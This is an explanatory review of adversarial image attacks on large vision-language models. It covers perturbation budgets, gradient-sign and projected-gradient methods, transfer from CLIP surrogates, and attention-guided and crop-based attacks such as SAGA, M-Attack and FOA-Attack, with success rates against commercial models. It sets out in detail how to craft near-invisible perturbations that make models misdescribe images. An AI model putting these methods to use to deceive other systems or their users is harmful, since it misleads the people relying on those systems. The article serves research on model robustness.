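# Attention-guided adversarial attacks on large vision-language models

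## What is being attacked, and what can the attacker change?

An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, but in a way that makes a machine-learning model misinterpret it. Large vision-language models (LVLMs) take an image and text and answer in text. These models, including the commercial ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are vulnerable to adversarial images. Attention-guided attacks are a recent way of making such images. The attacker takes a model whose internals are open, records which parts of the picture it draws on most while it writes a description, and uses this attention map to decide which parts to alter and when.

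Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, show what a successful attack looks like. They took a photograph of a dog, changed no colour value in it by more than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and uploaded the result to the ordinary web interfaces of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 with a request for a description. Claude's answer was "a collection of leatherworking tools laid out on grass", with shears, an awl, thread and a green cutting mat. The other two models also described tools in place of the dog. (This attack picks its regions by covering parts of the picture and watching how a model's answers change, so it is a cousin of the attention-guided ones, but the altered image is of the same kind.)

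The two researchers chose the tools in advance, which makes this a targeted attack. The false description the attacker wants is called the target text, though some attackers specify it with a second image. An untargeted attack only has to make the answer wrong. This is much easier, because almost any disruption to the model's recognition of the dog is enough, whereas a targeted attacker has to make the model see something specific in its place.

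### From pixels to words

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write a typical LVLM as three functions, one inside another:

$$y = L(M(f(I)),\, T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $T$ the user's text and $y$ the answer. The vision encoder $f$ turns the image into lists of numbers (vectors), the projector $M$ converts these into the format the language model $L$ uses for words, and $L$ writes the answer.

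According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3, for example, cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, with one vector for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 vectors. Each represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels, but only roughly, because the encoder mixes information between patches. A linear projection then brings these vectors to the width of the language model's own vectors.

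The projector can be very simple. In the original LLaVA, an early open LVLM, it is a single matrix that multiplies the encoder's output (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A token is the unit a language model works on, which for text is usually a word or part of one. Qwen3-VL also adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

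Past the projector, the image has no special status. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), describing the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, notes that the patch vectors simply enter the language model's context like those of any other token. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

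The image bears on every word, and a wrong first noun bears on every word after it.

So the language model receives only vectors, not pixels. If an attacker can push the dog's vectors close enough to those of a photograph of tools, a description of tools is a reasonable output, and more reasoning should help little. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results fit this. One version of their attack fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 64 of 100 images in its normal mode and on 60 of 100 with extended thinking. The attacker can also compute the change without using the language model. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses only the vision encoder, which substantially reduced memory use and computing time, and it still misled several models.

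### The perturbation budget

The perturbation is the change itself: one small number $\delta_i$ for every colour value in the image. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in these experiments, there are 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 such values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. The attacker accepts a perturbation budget ε, the most that any single value may change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

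The expression on the left, the L∞ norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers usually set ε to 16, which papers write as 16/255 because they scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. A value of 120 can then end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 5 anywhere from 0 to 21, because values can't go below 0.

"Budget" is a slightly misleading word for the L∞ limit, because each value has its own allowance and an attacker can use all 150,528 allowances in full. Regions compete instead for optimisation steps and for the total distortion that people will overlook. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, argue on these lines that updates to weakly influential regions add distortion without steering the model towards the target text. Zhang and colleagues do set a shared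 budget by fixing the average allowance per pixel, so they give important regions more by giving the background less.

The limit also only approximates what people notice. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) argues against adding faint noise to the whole picture because the noise changes nearly every pixel and its artefacts accumulate. Its attack alters at most four small areas, which may stand out, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

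The size of ε matters a great deal. Researchers track its effect with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images whose description a judge, usually a language model, scores as close enough to the target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran the stronger version of their attack on 100 image pairs at three budgets:

| ε | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
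| 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The judge's bar for "close enough" was low, which raises all nine figures, but the effect of the perturbation budget is still clear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks almost immune at ε = 8, while most attacks succeed at ε = 16, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

### Which way to move each value

The image has 150,528 values that can each go up or down, too many to search by trial and error. The attacker picks a score $\mathcal{L}$ that rises as the image comes closer to the target, and computes its gradient, which gives how much the score would change if each value alone rose slightly. One backward pass through a neural network computes the whole gradient. The attacker then raises the values whose gradient is positive and lowers those whose gradient is negative.

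Kwak and colleagues use only the sign of each slope and repeat this update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

The step size η is one unit on the 0–255 scale, and their attack runs for 300 steps. If the value that began at 120 has a positive slope every time, it rises by one with each update and reaches 136 after sixteen. The seventeenth update would make it 137, but clipping sets it back to 136. This clipping is the projection back into the budget, which moves any value beyond the limit back to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. The value then stays at 136 unless its slope changes sign. In practice, values do cluster near the limit. In an image of a butterfly that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy redirected towards a train, most changes are around +15 and −15.

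Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. For a small perturbation, the score changes by roughly the sum of each slope times its change, and following the signs of the slopes makes every term in that sum positive. If the slopes had an average size of one ten-millionth per unit, moving all 150,528 values by 16 in the directions that raise the score would add 16 × 150,528 × 0.0000001, or about 0.24, to a score that cannot exceed 1. Real scores are curved, so attackers take small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

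### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker has these for an open model (white-box access), but with a closed commercial model (black-box access) can only send images and see the answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, distinguish two kinds of black-box attack. Query-based attacks estimate the gradient from many answers, which takes a lot of computation. In transfer attacks, the attacker computes the perturbation on open surrogate models and then sends the finished image, unchanged, to the target model.

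A threat model is the set of assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. Zhang and colleagues use a strict one, in which the attacker does not know the target model's architecture, vision encoder or output probabilities and sends it no trial images. The attacker changes the image's pixels but not the user's question. The question's exact wording seems to matter little, at least among requests for a description. Across four phrasings, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack on GPT-5 had success rates between 90% and 93%.

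A perturbation may not transfer from the surrogate model to the target. Zhang and colleagues identify two conditions for transfer. First, the perturbation has to disturb both models' vision encoders, which may differ in patch size and training data. Second, the disturbance has to persist through the target's projector and language model and change the output text. Attackers commonly average over several surrogates to avoid relying on the quirks of one.

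The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose vectors share a single space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the similarity of the $N$ true pairings and lowered that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With their batches of 32,768 pairs, that is more than a billion false pairings at a time. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

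$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0.

This gives the attacker a score that does not involve the target model at all. Kwak and colleagues average the cosine between the altered image and the target text over $S$ surrogates, with $S = 3$ in their experiments:

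$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \cos\big(f^{\,i}_{\text{img}}(x_{\text{adv}}),\, f^{\,i}_{\text{txt}}(y_{\text{targ}})\big)$$

To raise this score for the dog photograph, the attacker adjusts its pixels until CLIP's vector for the image is close to CLIP's vector for a sentence about tools. Li and colleagues compare the altered image with a target image instead. There is some reason to expect the result to carry over to LVLMs, since developers often build them on CLIP or similar encoders. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL use versions of SigLIP, which is also trained on matched images and text. Outsiders cannot check which encoder a closed model uses, so the main evidence that attacks carry over to these models is their success rates.

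### Attention

Attention is the operation through which a language model gathers information from earlier tokens while it produces the next one. The model forms a query vector $q$ for the new word and a key vector $k_i$ for each earlier token, and gives each token a raw score $z_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

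$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Four patches of the dog photograph, showing the dog's head, its body, some grass and a fence, might have raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and the model combines the information from the patches in those proportions. Because the weights always sum to 1, a fall in the head's score would raise the weights of the other three patches even if their scores stayed the same.

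Cross-modal attention is the set of weights that link a word of the answer to the patches of the image. Some LVLMs have a separate component for it, but *Counting Circuits* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5 has none. In that model, the weights come from the language model's ordinary attention over a sequence that includes image tokens.

To make an attention map, Kwak and colleagues have an open LVLM describe the source image. For each content word in the description, they take the attention weights on the image tokens at one chosen layer, average them over the attention heads, and rescale them to sum to 1. This rescaling discards how much attention went to the image as a whole rather than to the text. They then average over the words and arrange the result on the patch grid. Some newer models have fewer layers to choose from. According to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), only one in every four layers of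 Qwen3.5 uses full attention, and the rest use a linear form that takes less compute.

An attacker with such a map must still decide which regions should receive the limited change, and in what order. The Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA) of Kwak and colleagues starts where attention is highest and widens the area in stages.

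## How did earlier image attacks work, and what changed when models began to answer in words?

Many of the techniques in SAGA are older than LVLMs. Researchers first worked out how to compute small perturbations and make them transfer between models by studying image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the usual test set in this research, has 1,000 labels.

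### One step or many

A classifier learns by reducing a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability for the image $x$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept the weights fixed and changed the image so that the loss rose:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

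The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full allowed amount, ε, at once. In the best-known example, a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after the image's pixel values change by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can store.

Researchers had earlier attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough, because the effects of many tiny changes add up. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects mostly cancel. On images of handwritten digits, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes allowed to each pixel were large, though, at up to a quarter of the brightness range, or about 64 on the 0–255 scale.

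The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives a targeted version of the formula. The attacker replaces the correct label $y$ with a chosen wrong label and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it, so that the loss for the wrong label falls.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterative version, with small steps of size $\alpha$ and a projection $\Pi$ back into the budget after each:

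$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, so they trained networks on PGD images as a general defence. The SAGA update is PGD with the classifier's loss replaced by a similarity to the target text.

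### Making the change transfer

Iterating has a cost. The more closely an attacker fits the perturbation to one network, the worse it tends to work on others. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared this to overfitting and proposed accumulating the gradients:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

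Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts all the steps on a common scale. Suppose the scaled slope for one pixel value alternates between +3 and −2. A plain iterative attack alternately raises and lowers the value and makes no net progress. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which are all positive, so the value keeps rising. Dong and colleagues also attacked several networks at once by averaging their raw outputs, because they reasoned that an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. LVLM attacks average over surrogates for the same reason.

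Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, changed what the surrogate receives. At each step, with probability 0.5, they enlarged the image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random positions before computing the gradient:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

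Here $T$ is the random transformation. This procedure gives little advantage to a perturbation that works only at one exact pixel alignment. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two later attacks on LVLMs, use random crops instead.

Xie and colleagues computed untargeted attacks on one classifier, Inception v3, and tested them on its successor, Inception v4:

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on the target |
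|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| Iterative, with input diversity | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| Iterative, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| Iterative, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% |

Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to transfer: the last four attacks are indistinguishable there.

However, input diversity does not always help. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) found that on ImageNet it raised transfer from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with one that had been adversarially trained, or trained to resist attacks. Even so, attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate transferred better. They tentatively suggest that random resizing averages out noise in the gradient, and that adversarially trained surrogates have little noise to remove.

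In all these formulas, $y$ is a position in a list. The attacker could replace the words "panda" and "gibbon" with the numbers 1 and 2 and get exactly the same perturbation, because the target models don't process language.

### Attention maps before LVLMs

Earlier attacks also used maps of important regions to place perturbations. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) scored each pixel by how much changing it would raise the output for a chosen wrong label and lower the outputs for the others. They called the result a saliency map and altered the highest-scoring pixels first, recomputing the map as they went. On handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen label 97% of the time and altered about 4% of the pixels on average.

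*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2020) used attention maps to make attacks transfer better between networks. The method estimated from gradients which internal features mattered most for a label and focused on disrupting them, on the theory that different networks rely on similar features. "Attention" here meant a feature's importance, since the networks were mostly convolutional and had no attention weights.

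Vision transformers do have such weights, because they use attention to pass information between image patches. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added up the attention each patch received from the others, chose the patch with the highest total and optimised the perturbation there.

By 2022, attackers had ranked image regions by a model's own signals, including attention weights, and altered the top-ranked regions first. Each map of ranked regions served an attack on a single label, but an LVLM can yield a different map for every word it writes.

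### What language changes

An attacker's goal is harder to specify when the model answers in free-form text. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that many sentences can describe an image that belongs to only one class. An attacker who wants "a man riding a horse" would presumably accept "a rider on horseback", so neither the loss nor the test of success can simply compare labels.

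The question also varies. A classifier always performs the same task, while a user may ask an LVLM for a caption, a count or the colour of a coat. A perturbation that changes one answer may leave the others correct.

Different words also draw on different parts of the picture. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a child in a snowsuit near a brown house, altered to make the house red. Maps of the altered image show that the features closest to "red" drew mainly on the house, and those closest to "snowsuit" on the child's clothes. The similarity to "red" rose from 0.18 to 0.36, while the similarity to "snowsuit" stayed about the same. This single example suggests that an attacker can aim at part of an answer, though the maps come from the component between vision and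 language, not from the language model itself.

### A sentence or a picture as the target

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted transfer attacks to this setting. Their attack, AttackVLM, uses surrogates such as CLIP and comes in two forms. The first matches the altered image to the target text $c$ directly, where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder:

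$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x+\delta)^\top g(c)$$

The second uses an image generator $h$, such as Stable Diffusion, to turn the target text into a picture, and matches image to image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} f(x+\delta)^\top f(h(c))$$

Image-to-image and image-to-text matching both ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8. On the surrogate models, matching to text looked far better. With one version of CLIP, an unrelated photograph scored 0.14 for similarity to the target text, and a generated picture of the target scored 0.31. Image-to-image matching reached 0.30 and image-to-text matching reached 0.57.

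The order reversed on the target models. Zhao and colleagues measured how similar each model's answer was to the target text, averaging over several CLIP text encoders:

| Target model | Unaltered image | Image-to-text | Image-to-image | Image-to-image, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
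| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

They attribute the reversal to overfitting. A score of 0.57 is itself a warning sign. If a perturbation matches a sentence much better than a picture of the sentence's content does, it is probably exploiting quirks of the surrogate.

Image-to-image matching outperformed image-to-text matching on all six models, but the margin was negligible on LLaVA and Img2Prompt because neither method had much effect on them. The image-to-text results for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for every text encoder, which may be a copying error. The last column adds a query-based stage, which improved results on every model but requires access to the target, unlike matching alone.

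The preference for pictures also seems to depend on the task. When Cao and colleagues reran both forms on BLIP-2, image-to-image matching had a higher success rate on captions (69.3% against 60.8%). Image-to-text matching did better on questions about one detail of an image (70.2% against 64.0%), and slightly better on GPT-4 (10.4% against 8.0%). One plausible reason is that a sentence can describe just the detail to change, while a generated picture introduces a whole new scene. The choice is therefore still open, which matters for SAGA because it matches to text.

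Zhao and colleagues also drew importance maps, but only to interpret the attack afterward. When they gave the model the target text as the question, the map for the altered image resembled the one for the target picture. Attention-guided attacks use such a map from the start, to choose where to perturb the image.

### Encoder, projector or final answer

An attacker also has to choose which parts of the model to use when computing the attack. An end-to-end attack computes the loss on the words of the final answer, so the gradient passes back through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder. This optimises the answer directly, but it requires a particular prompt and the weights of the whole LVLM.

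Wang and colleagues went to the other end of the pipeline. Their VT-Attack is untargeted and uses only the vision encoder's output, which consists of one vector per patch (a visual token) and a summary vector for the whole image. It maximises the sum of three terms:

$$\sum_i D(v_i^{\text{adv}}, v_i) \;+\; \sum_i D(v_i^{\text{adv}}, c_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{1+\cos(s^{\text{adv}}, t)}$$

The first term pushes each token $v_i^{\text{adv}}$ away from its original value $v_i$, with $D$ measuring the distance. For the second term, Wang and colleagues group the original tokens into clusters, which often correspond to objects, and push each token away from its cluster's centre $c_i$. The third term increases as the summary vector $s^{\text{adv}}$ becomes less similar to $t$, the vector for the image's true caption.

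They tested the attack on an LVLM called Otter, with ten prompts for each kind of request, and checked by hand whether the answers were wrong:

| Perturbation | Captions | General questions | Detailed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 8.9% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| End-to-end attack | 81.2% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| VT-Attack | 91.4% | 71.5% | 82.8% |

The end-to-end attack worked well on captions but was hardly better than noise on the other requests, presumably because it altered one answer and left most of the visual information intact. Damaging the visual tokens affects every question that depends on them. However, these results come from one model, and VT-Attack had access to that model's vision encoder, which someone attacking a closed model would not have.

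VT-Attack also does little to target the parts of an image that a caption describes. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of patches it disturbed most with the 20% most relevant to a description of the image. Patches in both sets made up 13% of all the patches in either, compared with about 11% for two sets of the same size chosen at random.

Cao and colleagues' Intermediate Projector Guided Attack (IPGA) is a targeted attack on the middle of the pipeline. It uses the Q-Former, a projector found in BLIP-2 and several other LVLMs. A Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from the image through attention. IPGA uses a version trained to match images with text but not yet tuned to any particular language model, which should help the attack transfer to other models.

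IPGA reuses the Q-Former's three training tasks as losses. One raises the similarity between the target text's vector $e$ and whichever query output $q_i$ already fits it best:

$$s = \max_i \cos(q_i^{\text{adv}}, e)$$

Another loss raises the probability that the Q-Former's text component generates the target text, and the last optimizes the image so that a yes-or-no classifier labels the image and text as a match. For attacks on a whole caption, Cao and colleagues add a loss on the ordinary CLIP encoders.

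In captioning tests on BLIP-2, IPGA succeeded on 87.4% of images. The best rival, *Chain of Attack* (2024), which describes the altered image again at every step, reached 74.5%. On LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, IPGA's lead was smaller, at 51.9% to 49.5%. These attacks also used the same vision encoder as each open model they targeted. On questions about single details, IPGA reached only 15.0% on GPT-4 and 10.6% on Gemini 2.5, but the best rivals did worse, at 10.4% and 6.2%.

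A variant for such questions keeps the query outputs least related to the target close to their original values. On BLIP-2, it left 85% of answers to unrelated questions correct, compared with 61% for *Chain of Attack*, and had a slightly higher success rate.

### How multimodal are these attacks?

Some attacks alter both the image and the text. *VLATTACK* (2023) searches for changes to the two together, and Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, perturb the image and replace one word of the text. Other attacks alter only the image and compute mostly on a vision encoder, so it is fair to question what is multimodal about them. But leaving the text alone is realistic for an attacker who plants an altered picture for others to upload, because that attacker usually has no control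 over the question.

The point about computation is stronger. AttackVLM's image-to-image form uses the target sentence to generate a picture, after which no text enters the gradient. Adding the caption term to VT-Attack raised average success on Otter only from 80.9% to 81.6%. Even IPGA gives the CLIP loss three-quarters of the weight when it attacks captions, the weighting that worked best in Cao and colleagues' tests.

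Computing on an encoder does not make an attack blind to language, though, since the encoder's output can be compared with text. What matters is where language enters:

| Attack | Where it computes the loss | What language contributes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD on classifiers | Class label | Nothing |
| AttackVLM, image-to-image | Image encoder | The target picture |
| AttackVLM, image-to-text | Image and text encoders | The target text |
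| VT-Attack | Visual tokens and summary vector | The true caption, in one term |
| IPGA | Projector and CLIP encoders | The target text and the original caption |
| End-to-end attack | Final answer | The prompt and the answer |

SAGA uses language in two ways. The target text determines which way each pixel value moves, as in AttackVLM's image-to-text form, and the words of an LVLM's description determine which regions to alter first. Only the second use distinguishes SAGA from an ordinary attack on CLIP.

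## Why do changes made through random crops carry over to closed models?

AttackVLM's image-to-image matching worked on several open LVLMs, but in tests by Li and colleagues on commercial models of early 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5), it succeeded on at most 2% of images. They examined the failures of this attack and two others and found that the perturbations looked like nearly uniform noise, with no recognisable shapes. The models gave vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6% to 29% of the failures on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and in 45% to 76% of those on Gemini 2.0. The noise apparently made the original picture harder for the models to recognise without adding anything definite in its place.

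### Matching one crop at a time

M-Attack, which Li and colleagues built in response, keeps the image-to-image objective but never settles on one view of the image. It repeats four operations 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop from the altered image, covering between half and all of its area, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Do the same with the target image.
3. Compute the cosine between the two crops' vectors on each of three CLIP surrogates, and average the three.
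4. Move every pixel value inside the source crop by one unit in the direction that raises the average, and clip the result to the perturbation budget.

Successive crops always overlap, which keeps the content consistent, and usually differ at the edges, which adds new detail. They also cover the middle of the image more often than the edges. A square crop with half the image's area has sides 71% as long as the image's, so it always contains the centre and rarely reaches any given corner. Li and colleagues found that the perturbation gathers in the centre.

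The proposed explanation is that cropping puts recognisable details of the target into local areas, and different models recognise the same objects. Cropping also reduces overfitting. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the target models, the same pattern as in AttackVLM's image-to-text form. Rotating or shifting the source image instead of cropping it worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Cropping the target image made little difference. Using one surrogate instead of three cut success by about 40%. Surrogates with small patches contributed fine detail, and those with large patches contributed overall shape.

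In 2025, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 image pairs against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% against the reasoning model o1, but only 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge counted any similarity above 0.3 as a success. Under a stricter test, only 13% of GPT-4o's answers matched every keyword that people had assigned to the target image, such as "kid, eating, cake".

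### Perturbations prepared in advance

Two other attacks that often serve as baselines do not optimise each image separately. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn any target image into noise. A fixed CLIP encoder reduces the target image to 512 numbers, and a decoder expands these into a full-size perturbation. During training on LAION-400M, a large public image collection, they added the noise to unrelated pictures and adjusted the decoder until CLIP's vector for the sum matched the target better than it matched other images. The finished network makes a perturbation in a single pass, but the perturbation does not depend on the picture it will be added to. In Li and colleagues' tests, AnyAttack reached 42% on GPT-4o, the best result among the earlier attacks.

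*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses the same perturbation for every image, optimised against a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders. Each step uses only a few encoders, mostly those the perturbation works least well on, plus some that earlier steps rarely used. The attack is usually untargeted, although a variant steers all images towards one chosen text. A single perturbation can't have a different target for each image, so it is unsurprising that X-Transfer succeeds at most 1% of the time in Kwak and colleagues' comparison, where every image has its own target text.

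### Patches as well as the whole image

M-Attack matches only the encoder's summary vector for the whole image. FOA-Attack keeps the random crops and also matches the patch vectors (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*).

There are too many patch vectors to compare usefully one by one, so the attack first groups them into three clusters per image and represents each cluster by its centre. It then pairs the clusters of the altered image, $u_a$, with those of the target image, $v_b$, by optimal transport, a method for moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost:

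$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\,\big(1 - \cos(u_a, v_b)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of cluster $a$ assigned to cluster $b$. Suppose the dog photograph has one cluster for the dog and one for the grass, and the target image has one for the tools and one for the cutting mat. If matching dog to tools has a cost of 0.7 and grass to mat 0.4, the total is 1.1. If dog to mat is 0.9 and grass to tools 0.8, the total is 1.7. The algorithm mostly uses the pairing with the lower total, though it allows some mixing, and the attack changes the pixels to reduce that total further. This local loss is added to the whole-image loss with a weight of 0.2. FOA-Attack also gives less weight to surrogates whose loss is already falling quickly.

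On 1,000 image pairs, with a stricter success threshold of 0.5, FOA-Attack succeeded 75.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 77.3% on GPT-4.1, compared with 60.3% and 60.8% for M-Attack. Both attacks rarely succeeded on Claude 3.5, where FOA-Attack reached 11.9% and M-Attack 6.0%. Part of FOA-Attack's gain may come from a second try, because it runs again with five clusters if the run with three fails. On a sample of 100 images, M-Attack reached 73% on GPT-4o, FOA-Attack with three clusters 76%, and FOA-Attack with the second run 81%. The second run nearly doubled the computing time, from 113 minutes to 217.

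The pairing also has a weakness in that it must match every cluster, even if the other image contains nothing similar. In a follow-up, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that these forced matches can produce misleading gradients, and they loosen the requirement for clusters that match poorly.

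### Why overlapping crops disagree

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), four of the five researchers behind M-Attack found a more basic problem with the cropping itself. They held the target crop fixed, drew two random source crops and compared their gradients over the pixels both crops contained. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the crops share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two crops 200 pixels square, offset sideways by 22 pixels, share 178 of 222 columns, so their IoU is 0.80.

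Overlapping crops can produce very different gradients, even though they share pixels. The cosine similarity between their gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops' intersection over union (IoU) dropped under 0.8. When the target crop also varied, as it does in M-Attack, the similarity between gradients from consecutive steps was close to zero.

Vision transformers cause much of the inconsistency between gradients from overlapping crops. Their patch grid is fixed, so shifting the picture changes which pixels share a patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, a shift of 8 pixels fills every patch half with its old contents and half with its neighbour's. This changes the patch vectors, which changes the attention between patches and then the gradient for every pixel. The gradients also have large values at only a few pixels, so two similar patterns misaligned by a few pixels barely match. ResNet-50,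 a convolutional network without such a grid, gave consistent gradients when crops overlapped heavily.

M-Attack probably worked because the gradients from different crops, though almost unrelated, still have something in common. Two random directions among about 100,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even 0.05 would be a real signal. Over 300 steps, the common part adds up while much of the rest cancels.

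Cropping the target image changes the attack's goal, whereas cropping the source image changes only which view of the altered image the attacker is working on. If one crop of the target shows the tools and the next shows mostly grass, the attack pulls the dog photograph towards tools and then towards grass. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that cropping the target added little.

### Averaging over crops

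The remedy for the source side is to take $K$ crops at each step and average their gradients. Zhao and colleagues treat each crop's gradient as a common direction $\mu$ plus an error specific to that crop. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two crops, they bound the variance of the average by

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

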